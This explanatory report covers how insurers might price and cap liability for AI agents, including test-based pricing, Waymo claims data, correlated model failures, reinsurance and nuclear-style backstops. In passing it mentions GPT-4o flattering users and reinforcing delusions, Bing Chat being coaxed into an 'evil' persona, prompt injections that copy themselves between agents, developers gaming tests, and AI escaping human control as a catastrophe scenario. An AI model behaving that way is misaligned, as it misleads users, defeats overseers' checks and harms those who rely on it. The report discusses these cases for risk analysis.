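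Ideally, insurers would measure exposure directly by how much a customer uses its agents. They normally use revenue or company size, but these are crude measures. A large firm with one agent that summarises internal documents may be a much smaller risk than a small firm whose agents deal with every customer. Trout and colleagues suggest counting requests to the underlying model, or the volume of text it processes, through telemetry, which is usage and performance data that a system sends automatically to another party. Commercial motor insurers already collect driving data similarly. Pricing by usage would stop occasional users from subsidising heavy ones. Volume alone can still misrepresent risk, since a thousand payments may carry more risk than a million summaries, so for a refund agent it would be better to count refunds.

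The system specification adjustment covers features that probably affect risk, even when nobody can say exactly how much. Trout and colleagues mention one guideline, the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, look up confidential records and act on them. Most refund agents would break this rule because they read customers' messages, see their orders and send them money.

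The quality of the safeguards matters too. For example, many defences against prompt injection try to recognise malicious text, and an inventive attacker may get past them. A technique called CaMeL gives a firmer guarantee by separating the agent's instructions from the data it reads. Trout and colleagues argue that the premium should reflect this difference. They note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

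The sector adjustment accounts for the same error costing more in some businesses than in others. An agent's mistake at a brokerage could lead to regulatory action as well as a client's lawsuit, while a mistake in a retailer's stock system may only cause a product to run out. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for failures that could hit many customers together, and Trout and colleagues are least certain about this term.

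### A refund agent that passes 3,000 tests

Suppose a retailer wants to insure a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The insurer's testers give it 3,000 realistic requests and it handles every one correctly. The insurer can't conclude that the error rate is zero, because an agent that makes one error in every 10,000 requests would pass the same test about 74% of the time.

A run of 3,000 correct results can be used to estimate an upper bound on the agent's error rate. If the agent makes an error on a fraction p of requests, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

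The agent issues 200,000 refunds a year, and each error costs $400 on average. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 200 errors and a loss of $80,000. The expected loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $80,000 a year.

The agent would have to pass 30,000 tests without an error to bring the upper figure down to $8,000. A single failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the upper figure to about $126,500.

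The insurer could narrow the range if it had tested many similar agents. It could then use the same credibility calculation as for the vans, with test results in place of claims. Suppose the agents' average error rate was 0.2%, and k was 1,000 test tasks. The retailer's agent would have a Z of 3,000/4,000, or 0.75, and its estimated error rate would be 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2%, or 0.05%. The expected loss would be $40,000.

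The insurer might then take 10% off because staff approve large refunds, make no adjustment for retail, add 10% for shared failures and allow a 10% profit margin. The premium would be $40,000 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 1.1 / 0.9, or $44,000 before expenses and capital. All of these adjustments are guesses. The discount would count the staff's work twice if they also approved large refunds during the test, because the low error rate would already reflect it.

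A deductible makes the insurer's uncertainty worse, because a rise in the error rate can increase the insurer's payments by a much larger factor than the retailer's losses. Suppose the retailer pays the first $50,000 of its losses each year, and a clean test is consistent with a true error rate of either 0.05% or 0.1%. At 0.05%, losses will usually be around $40,000 and the insurer will pay almost nothing. At 0.1%, losses will be around $80,000 and the insurer will pay about $30,000.

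All of this assumes that the test requests were independent and resembled real ones. If the testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each a hundred times, the result may be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. The upper bound would then be about 10%, which implies a loss of roughly $8 million a year. Real customers also include fraudsters. A fraudster who finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund can reuse it and share it, so the errors will not arrive at a steady rate.

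### Do test scores predict claims?

A June 2026 report from Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, concluded that insurers can't rely on existing tests of AI models. It was written by Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Pocock mainly criticizes benchmarks, which are standard tests that score different models on the same tasks. Benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers want to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together.

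Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two examples from the report. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. When the best models all score close to the maximum, the scores do little to help insurers tell good risks from bad ones. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

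This criticism may not weaken the formula above much, because the two sides mostly agree on what a good test would look like. Trout and colleagues also call benchmarks blunt instruments of limited use for pricing a specific system, and they want insurers to test the customer's own agent on its own work. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants tests that measure how consistently a system makes decisions and how it fails, using real-world inputs and attacks, and repeated as models change.

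Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers on technology, raises a harder objection in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. He argues that underwriters need evidence that a test result correlates with how often losses occur, corresponds to how much they cost, and allows an insurer to model a whole group of policies. He has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate all three. He adds that the measured rate of invented answers changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. Armilla and AIUC both test systems and sell insurance on them, so their results aren't independent.

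Some insurers may have better evidence that they keep private. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations in its underwriting, and Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026), Munich Re's Michael von Gablenz says that his team of research scientists has developed a dedicated pricing method, and that adding questions to an application form is not enough. Outsiders can't judge how well the method works without seeing its results.

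Munich Re's product also avoids part of the problem because it is a performance warranty, which pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. The insurer needs to predict the model's measured accuracy, which it can estimate from tests much more directly than it could estimate the number of lawsuits. Such a warranty is less helpful to a business whose agent stays above the threshold but makes one disastrous decision.

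Trout and colleagues respond to the lack of evidence by arguing that the traditional alternative, tables of past claims, is worse because the tables would go out of date too quickly to predict future claims. A simple calculation supports this. An insurer with 1,000 customers and about ten claims a year would need a decade to collect 100 claims, and hardly any of the agents from the first year would still be in use by then.

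But tests aren't necessarily a good guide just because claims tables are a poor one. Trout and colleagues themselves list "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers will learn from the first stage of auditing, and insurers will need claims to learn it. If customers in the worse half of test scores have twice as many claims as those in the better half, an insurer would need about 70 claims to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take the insurer above seven years, but ten such insurers that shared their data could do it in under a year.

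Scores from realistic tests may stay useful for longer than a table of past claims. A new model may change how often agents fail, but the agents that do worse in the tests may well remain the riskier ones. If so, insurers could keep using the scores to rank customers while they revise the overall level of prices. This is plausible but not established, and it would not hold if developers learned to pass the tests without making their agents safer.

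Testing can also be expensive. According to Gallagher Re's report, running one general set of tests, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. If testing a refund agent cost the same, doing it four times a year would cost nearly $20,000, about half the agent's expected loss of $40,000. A large bank could absorb this, but for a small retailer the cost of testing might make the policy not worth buying.

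Insurers also need access to the system. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Pocock argues that nobody can meaningfully price the risk of a model that independent evaluators can't test. He expects insurers to charge for their uncertainty instead, or to treat a developer's size and brand as a sign of safety. His argument seems a little too strong for insurers of deployers, since a deployer with access to a restricted model could let the insurer's testers try its finished agent, if the developer's terms allow it. The problem is more serious for insurers of the developer.

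### What most insurers use instead

Freddie Scarratt, another Gallagher Re executive, told The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, that insurers can either use lawsuits to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, or connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them. Testudo takes the first approach, though Proeve describes its litigation data as still thin.

Lawsuits provide real cost data, but a few large cases can dominate the average. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright payment to writers is an extreme example. If an insurer added it to 99 cases that cost $1 million each, the average would rise from $1 million to about $16 million. That case concerned how a developer trained its models, so it is of very little use for pricing a retailer's refund agent. An insurer has to decide which cases are relevant before it calculates anything. Court records also don't show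 how many agents ran all year without a lawsuit, so the insurer needs a measure of use from another source to estimate how often lawsuits occur.

Most insurers do neither. As Proeve explains in Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can buy ordinary errors and omissions cover with an AI endorsement from insurers such as Hiscox, Hartford and Vouch. The premium depends on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for any other software company. Two firms that match on these factors would pay the same even if only one of them lets its AI agents move money.

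Insurers that do ask about AI mostly ask about governance, such as who approves a new system and when a person must review its decisions. Proeve doubts that this is enough, because of what happened to cyber insurers. Applicants told them they required a second login step, but by his account about half had not set it up properly. Cyber insurers began checking such answers independently only after the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

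Still, Zhu notes that cyber insurers set premiums before they had an extensive record of losses. They assessed customers' exposure and worked through possible scenarios, with support from reinsurers. Zhu expects AI insurance to develop the same way and regards developers' safety tests as evidence of how losses might happen, but not as a replacement for loss experience. For the refund agent, an insurer would estimate how much a successful fraud might cost and how quickly staff would notice it, then charge enough to stay solvent if those estimates were wrong.

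### Waymo: an autonomous system with a claims record

Driverless cars are an example of an autonomous system with a real claims record. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and in 2024 it published a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its liability claims over 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers. The study used liability claims as a proxy for collisions that were the driver's fault (Waymo, 2024). The human figures came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, and a second comparison used only newer cars with driver-assistance systems.

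Jang reports the claim counts and the reductions. The intervals below are the standard ones for counts of this size.

| Type of claim | Waymo claims | 95% interval for the count | Reduction against all human drivers | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 92% | 90% |

At these percentages, human drivers would have caused roughly 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Even if Waymo's true rates were at the top of their intervals, the reductions would be about 77% for property damage and 71% for injuries. This is strong evidence that Waymo had fewer claims, but the size of the reduction is much less certain for injuries because that estimate is based on only two claims.

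An earlier study by the same companies shows why insurers should be careful with small counts. Waymo had no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, a reduction of 100%, but by the rule of three its true rate could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles. The later study found two injury claims, or about 0.08 per million miles.

The human baseline may also be inaccurate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the earlier study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive each year. If they drove less than Swiss Re assumed, their true claim rate was higher and Waymo's advantage was larger, and the reverse is true if they drove more. Waymo also has an interest in the result. The comparison covers the number of claims, but an insurer also needs their cost to set a premium.

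Even so, data like this would be very useful to an insurer of AI agents. Miles are a natural unit of exposure, there is a large record of human driving to compare with, and people whose cars are hit have a strong incentive to claim. But if an AI agent gives a customer too large a refund, the customer is unlikely to report it and the retailer may never discover the error, so a low number of claims would not necessarily mean that the agent was working well.

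Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Jang uses more recent data, the 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. Over an estimated 116 million miles, that is 5.59 crashes per million miles. This is about thirteen times the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study, but a company may have to report a crash that never leads to a claim against it, so the difference doesn't mean that Waymo's cars became more dangerous. Insurers who count AI incidents in the news have the opposite problem, because their counts miss the many expensive errors that never become public.

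Jang applies credibility weighting to each city's crashes:

| City | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, which is how much driving a city would need for its own record to count for half of its estimate. None of the four cities has that much. Austin's crash rate is far higher than the other cities', but its estimate is close to San Francisco's because the insurer gives so little weight to Austin's 7 million miles.

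The weights are low despite the 74 crashes because Jang found that the crash rate within each city varied widely between software versions and quarters. Some of this variation may come from the mileage figures, which Jang had to estimate from Waymo's published totals. But software updates are still a difficulty for the method, because each release can change the behaviour of every Waymo car at once, whereas human drivers as a group change slowly.

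Crash rates are even harder to estimate for a new city. Jang tries to predict them for Miami, Boston and Denver by giving the most weight to data from cities with similar roads and traffic. For Miami, the 95% range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold range. The central estimates for all three cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also well below the lowest rate in the table, which is a good reason not to base a premium on them. The Miami estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.30 if there were no crashes in the first million miles, and rise to 2.13 if there were three. An insurer could reasonably start with a high price and a low coverage limit, then revise both every few months as the miles accumulate. It could do the same for the refund agent if the retailer reliably counts refunds and errors and tells the insurer when the underlying model changes.

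## How do insurers handle one failure that hits many customers?

A software update can change how every Waymo car drives on the same day, and an update to a foundation model can do the same to thousands of companies' agents. An insurer could price each agent's risk correctly and still go bankrupt if many of them failed together. The formula from Trout and colleagues accounts for this danger with a single adjustment, the accumulation loading, which can easily become the largest part of the premium.

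### Why pooling fails when losses share a cause

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. The total should exceed $19 million no more than once in 200 years on average. Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive this 1-in-200-year loss.

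If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update costs 300 of these customers $1 million each, expected claims rise by only $3 million. But a year with the fault costs about $307 million, with $300 million from the update and about $7 million in ordinary claims from the other 700 customers. Such a year comes about once a century, so the 1-in-200-year loss rises to about $307 million.

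| | Independent losses only | With the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $13 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $30 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $307 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $294 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $0.7 million | $23.5 million |
| Price per policy before expenses | $10,700 | $36,500 |

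Expected claims have risen by 30%, but the price has more than tripled. An insurer with a lot of unrelated business could hold less capital, since the same capital would also cover its other risks. It would still have to charge substantially for the common fault.

Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the general result. Let q be the yearly chance of a common fault, a the average claim per policy in an ordinary year, and b the average in a year with the fault. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

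q(1 − q)(b − a)²

In the example, q is 1%, a is $10,000 and b is $307,000, so the standard deviation per policy approaches about $29,600 as the number of policies grows. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,100 at 1,000 policies and $310 at 100,000. The common fault keeps it above twice the expected claim however many policies the insurer sells, provided the fault still hits 30% of customers. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers must combine good pricing with limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop, which is a government promise to pay losses above some level.

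### What different companies' agents have in common

The most obvious common cause is the foundation model, since most agents run on models from the same three providers. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar change could make the refund agents at every shop using the model a little too willing to believe customers. A provider can also retire a model, which forces many businesses to switch to a replacement that behaves differently.

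Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups work well in an outage, which everybody notices, but are much less useful when the model keeps working and makes slightly worse decisions, because nobody knows to switch.

Agents also share cloud suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. A fault in a popular application can also affect all of its customers. For example, security researchers found a fault in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data held by every business using its agents.

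Some weaknesses affect agents regardless of provider. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another, as well as flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way of connecting agents to tools. An insurer that spread its customers across providers would still be exposed to these weaknesses. Trout and colleagues know of no such attack that has persisted or caused a major loss. They also note that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a flaw is less likely to go unnoticed for decades, as the harm from some toxic products did.

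AI agents can cause losses for many customers at once by influencing one another, even if no supplier has made a mistake. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot apparently picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes through similar feedback loops. Insurers have little research on such failures to draw on. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study them full-time.

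A court ruling can also cause losses at many companies without any technical failure. If an appeal court widened deployers' liability for advice given by their AI agents, claims against all deployers could rise together. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable, partly because most deployments are narrow, but they expect this to change quickly. AIUC would gain if insurers took that warning seriously, but it seems reasonable because businesses are giving agents more authority while relying on the same few suppliers.

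### Catastrophe scenarios

Too few AI failures have hit many customers at once for insurers to estimate their frequency from claims. Insurers can instead use catastrophe scenarios, in which they describe a particular event and estimate what it would cost. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published such scenarios for cyberattacks.

In a possible AI scenario, an update makes one model approve fraudulent invoices for two days. Of the insurer's 1,000 customers, 400 use the model's provider, and 250 of those run the affected model. Of these 250, 100 notice the problem and switch to a backup before losing anything. If the other 150 lose $300,000 each, the scenario costs $45 million. The insurer can compare this with its capital and decide how much reinsurance to buy.

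Getting the numbers is the difficult part. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services, tools and data sources. An insurer could ask each applicant which model it uses, but the answer may be wrong a month later. The insurer would also need to know what tools and data the agents share, which many customers may not know.

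Insurers shouldn't rely on a single return period either. If the common fault in the earlier example had a yearly chance of one in 300 instead of one in 100, the 1-in-200-year loss would fall from $307 million to about $20 million. The insurer would appear almost as safe as with independent losses, although the same fault could still bankrupt it. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include 1-in-250-year losses, but that would miss this fault too. Insurers therefore also need to estimate the cost of a bad event regardless of its estimated probability.

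Governments can encourage this work cheaply. Each year, the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that it choose an AI-enabled attack one year.

### Limits, event definitions and reinsurance

The simplest protection is a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss within a policy. If each customer in the earlier example could claim at most $200,000 for a failure of the foundation model, the faulty update would cost the insurer $60 million instead of $300 million. The price per policy would fall from about $36,500 to about $15,100, but the affected customers would bear the other $240 million themselves. Zhu recommends a dedicated AI aggregate, which caps a policyholder's total AI claims for the year.

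Whether a failure that hits many customers counts as one event or several depends on the policy's aggregation clauses, and that count could have decided the payout in a case like the Hugging Face breach. Suppose a software firm's agent makes the same error at 50 clients, and each client claims $400,000 from the firm. If the firm's policy pays up to $1 million per event and $10 million a year, the insurer owes $1 million if the errors count as one event and $10 million if they count as 50. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

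Courts often judge whether losses are connected by how close they were in time and place. That test is little help when an agent repeats an error in thirty countries over six months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies name the connecting factor, such as one faulty dataset. This makes the insurer's payment to a single policyholder more predictable, but the same dataset could still cause claims under hundreds of other policies.

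The insurer needs reinsurance to cover a failure that hits many customers. Zhu recommends two forms while loss data remains scarce. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and claims. A 50% quota share would cut the insurer's cost in the year of the fault from $307 million to about $154 million, but it would also halve the insurer's premiums, so the loss would be just as large relative to premiums. Aggregate reinsurance covers the part of a year's total claims above a threshold. With a $25 million threshold, the reinsurer would pay about $282 million in the year of the fault and almost nothing in most other years.

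The reinsurer expects to pay about $2.8 million a year on average, but it must have the $282 million available. It can keep that money available more cheaply than the insurer can if it also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the model fault. This advantage shrinks if the reinsurer takes on too much AI risk. If it sold the same cover to ten insurers whose customers used the same model, one fault could cost it $2.8 billion. Cyber insurers already pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues, so AI insurers will probably depend heavily on what reinsurers are willing to accept.

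### Excluding failures of the foundation model

Insurers can also refuse to cover the common fault. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach today is to exclude losses from upstream foundation models. They report that insurers currently control accumulation mainly through such exclusions and low coverage limits. In the example, an exclusion brings the price back to about $10,700 but leaves customers to bear the whole $300 million loss.

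The wording of an exclusion could easily remove too much cover. Trout and colleagues would exclude failures including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Most hallucinations begin in the foundation model, so this exclusion could remove cover for an isolated case of an invented refund policy, which poses little accumulation risk. An insurer could instead exclude a defect only if it caused losses at, say, 50 businesses. But then a policyholder might not know whether its loss was covered until other businesses had reported theirs.

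Under either version, the insurer must establish whose fault the loss was. Suppose a retailer's refund agent pays out $600,000 in undeserved refunds in the week after a model update. The update may have made the agent approve refunds too easily. But the retailer had also told the agent that week to put customer satisfaction first, and its database was supplying an outdated refund policy. The exclusion would apply if the model caused the loss, but not if the retailer's instructions or data did.

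A claims adjuster could investigate by rerunning the original requests on the foundation model alone, without the retailer's instructions, tools or data, and then adding those parts back one at a time. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 1% of the requests with the old model and instructions, 2% when only the model changes, and 15% when only the instructions change. The retailer's instructions would be the likely main cause. The adjuster would need to run each request many times because the agent may answer differently each time.

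This is possible only if somebody kept the requests, the instructions, the data that the agent retrieved and the version of the model, and if the provider still offers that version. If the agent followed instructions on a malicious web page, the page may have changed since. Trout and colleagues consider the foundation-model exclusion effectively unenforceable without such records. In American and English law, the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would often have to pay when the evidence was missing. Few claims would justify a full investigation, but nobody knows in advance which ones will, so an insurer that relies on the exclusion to avoid bankruptcy has a strong reason to care about its customers' logs.

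Good records won't always identify a single cause. If the new model and the new instructions each doubled the error rate, the insurer would need a rule for dividing the loss, and Zhu wants policies to include such rules. Xu and colleagues would adjust the cover to the quality of the evidence. A wrongful change to a database is easy to verify and could receive ordinary cover. Claims over a model's output are often harder to verify, so the policyholder might have to share the cost. Failures from a shared model update would have a separate layer of cover.

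### What cover do the model developers have?

A deployer whose insurance excludes a loss might try to recover it from the model's provider. Xu and colleagues note that providers often contractually disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, such as a customer's lost business. The deployer could therefore bear much of the loss.

If a developer does have to pay, it is unclear how much its insurers would cover. Little is public about the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold, including their limits and exclusions. Judging by the products on sale, specialist AI cover could pay for only a small part of a very large loss. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright payment, for example, was thirty times Munich Re's maximum limit.

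Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from covering deployers before they take on much of developers' catastrophic risk. That order makes sense for insurers, since deployers are numerous and their losses are usually smaller. But it means developers, whose errors could spread furthest, may be among the last to get adequate cover.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers could absorb AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. They think private insurers would provide virtually no cover for losses above about $50 billion, such as those from attacks with engineered diseases, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control.

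Only the AIUC-led report gives this threshold, which it calls a rule of thumb and does not derive. The report puts American losses from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 at tens of billions of dollars, and those from the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion. Insurers pay only part of such economic losses, so these figures don't show exactly how much private insurers can cover. But the threshold is more than three times the yearly premiums of the whole cyber insurance market, so AI insurers probably could not cover losses far above it on their own.

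Insurers usually make large risks manageable by limiting how much they will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) treats these limits as one way to satisfy a classical test of insurability, which requires the maximum possible loss to be bounded. But a limit bounds only the insurer's loss, and victims may still bear any losses above it.

A developer may also be what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning it lacks the money to pay what a court might order. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, but could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected liability is $50 million. A precaution that removes the risk for $200 million a year would be worth it for society, but not for the developer.

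### How insurers priced nuclear accidents

Nuclear power raised similar difficulties in its early decades. Accidents were rare but could be enormously expensive, and insurers had few past claims to study. Trout and colleagues report that insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at roughly one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. They say a later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

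The gap between the two estimates greatly affects the price. For every $100 million that an accident would cost the insurer, the first estimate implies an expected loss of $250,000 per reactor each year, and the second implies $5,000. An insurer that relied on the official figure could have charged about a fiftieth of what it needed to cover its expected losses.

This story is convenient for a company that wants insurers to price AI without much claims data, so it should be checked. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The chance of at least one serious accident by then would have been about 71% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the official rate. One accident can't establish a rate, but it fits the insurers' estimate far better than the official one.

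According to Trout and colleagues, much of the nuclear insurers' accuracy came from their in-house engineers and extensive inspections. AI insurers could copy that approach, but AI systems change much faster than reactors. The causes of nuclear accidents are also better understood. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear by comparison. The nuclear record is a reason to try pricing these risks, but it doesn't guarantee that the first estimates will be good.

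### The layers of nuclear cover

Nuclear accidents were too large for private insurers, even with good estimates. In 1957, the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for an accident and divides the cost into layers. Trout and colleagues give the approximate amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
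| Second | The nuclear power industry collectively | $13 billion |
| Third | Government | No amount given |

The $13 billion in the second layer is collected after an accident rather than held in a fund. The owners of all the reactors pay, including those who had nothing to do with the accident. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $137 million per reactor. The third layer is less certain than the table suggests, because the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims but does not guarantee a particular sum.

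Europe has a similar arrangement under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes its three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. The paper cautions that an AI version could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. A radiation release from a reactor is much easier to recognise than, for example, an AI system's contribution to a terrorist attack.

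### Making developers carry the risk

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear model to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Trout wrote the paper as an independent researcher, before he led the AIUC report. Developers would have strict liability for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not the deployer or other suppliers. Exclusive liability would reduce accumulation, because insurers could otherwise pay under several companies' policies for the same disaster. The law would also cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance.

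Trout argues that compulsory insurance would correct a bias in the AI race. The developers who most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they hesitate less. A premium makes them pay a definite amount now instead of hoping to avoid an uncertain cost later. Compulsory insurance also prevents adverse selection, because safer developers can't opt out.

Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which also arranges safety inspections of its members. A developers' mutual could fund safety research that no member would pay for alone, and its members would have good reason to monitor each other closely. But it would not pool risk very well. If five developers split a $50 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion, perhaps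 just when the disaster had scared away their customers and investors.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster occurs. Because the trust holds the full amount from the start, investors cannot fail to pay. This also makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some scholars hope that the price of an AI catastrophe bond would reveal what investors collectively know about the risk. But Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before the bond was sold.

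### A government programme, or larger damages in court

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for risks that no private insurer could cover. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover its liability for a disaster. Trout prefers this to government reinsurance because the developer would pay the fee directly rather than through an insurer.

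The fee should depend on the danger, which the developer may understand better than the government does. Trout would therefore survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Suppose 30% say that a planned training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the experts had predicted on average that only 15% would say so. The people who gave that answer earn a reward because it was twice as common as expected. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

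Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, having independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and fining those who collude. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it works, it can only get experts to report what they believe, and they may be wrong. The official nuclear estimate, for example, may have been honest and still about fifty times too low.

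The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to set the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive $4 million. The scheme would encourage developers to support research that benefits all of them.

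Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped write the AIUC-led report, has proposed using the courts instead. In Trout's description, courts would award punitive damages for smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. A court might add the $100 million of expected loss to the ordinary damages. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it could still afford to.

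Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. A catastrophe might also happen without a smaller incident first, and juries would struggle to estimate the probabilities. Developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer. These are serious problems, but Trout's own programme needs probability estimates too, and Weil's approach would at least use evidence from real incidents.

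### Would a backstop make developers less careful?

A developer that knows the government will pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Some evidence for this concern comes from terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose lenders required the cover. The government then created a backstop, which brought insurers back. Trout and colleagues call the backstop a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

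Trout replies that a developer's liability is already capped at what it can pay before going bankrupt. If the law set the cap well above that amount and required insurance up to it, the developer would bear more of the cost of its risks than it does now. This is a good answer for a developer that could pay only $50 billion and had to insure for $200 billion. It fails for a developer worth more than the cap, so lawmakers would have to raise the cap as developers grew. Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would reduce their activity instead. Critics of the industry may want that reduction when the possible harm is so large.

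Another reply is that the government is already the insurer of last resort. Trout argues that it can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. Developers may therefore expect a rescue whether or not a law provides for one. With a formal programme, the government could at least charge for its protection and demand security measures. Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has made a modest profit for the government. That profit is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because an insurer of a very rare disaster will usually make money until the disaster happens.

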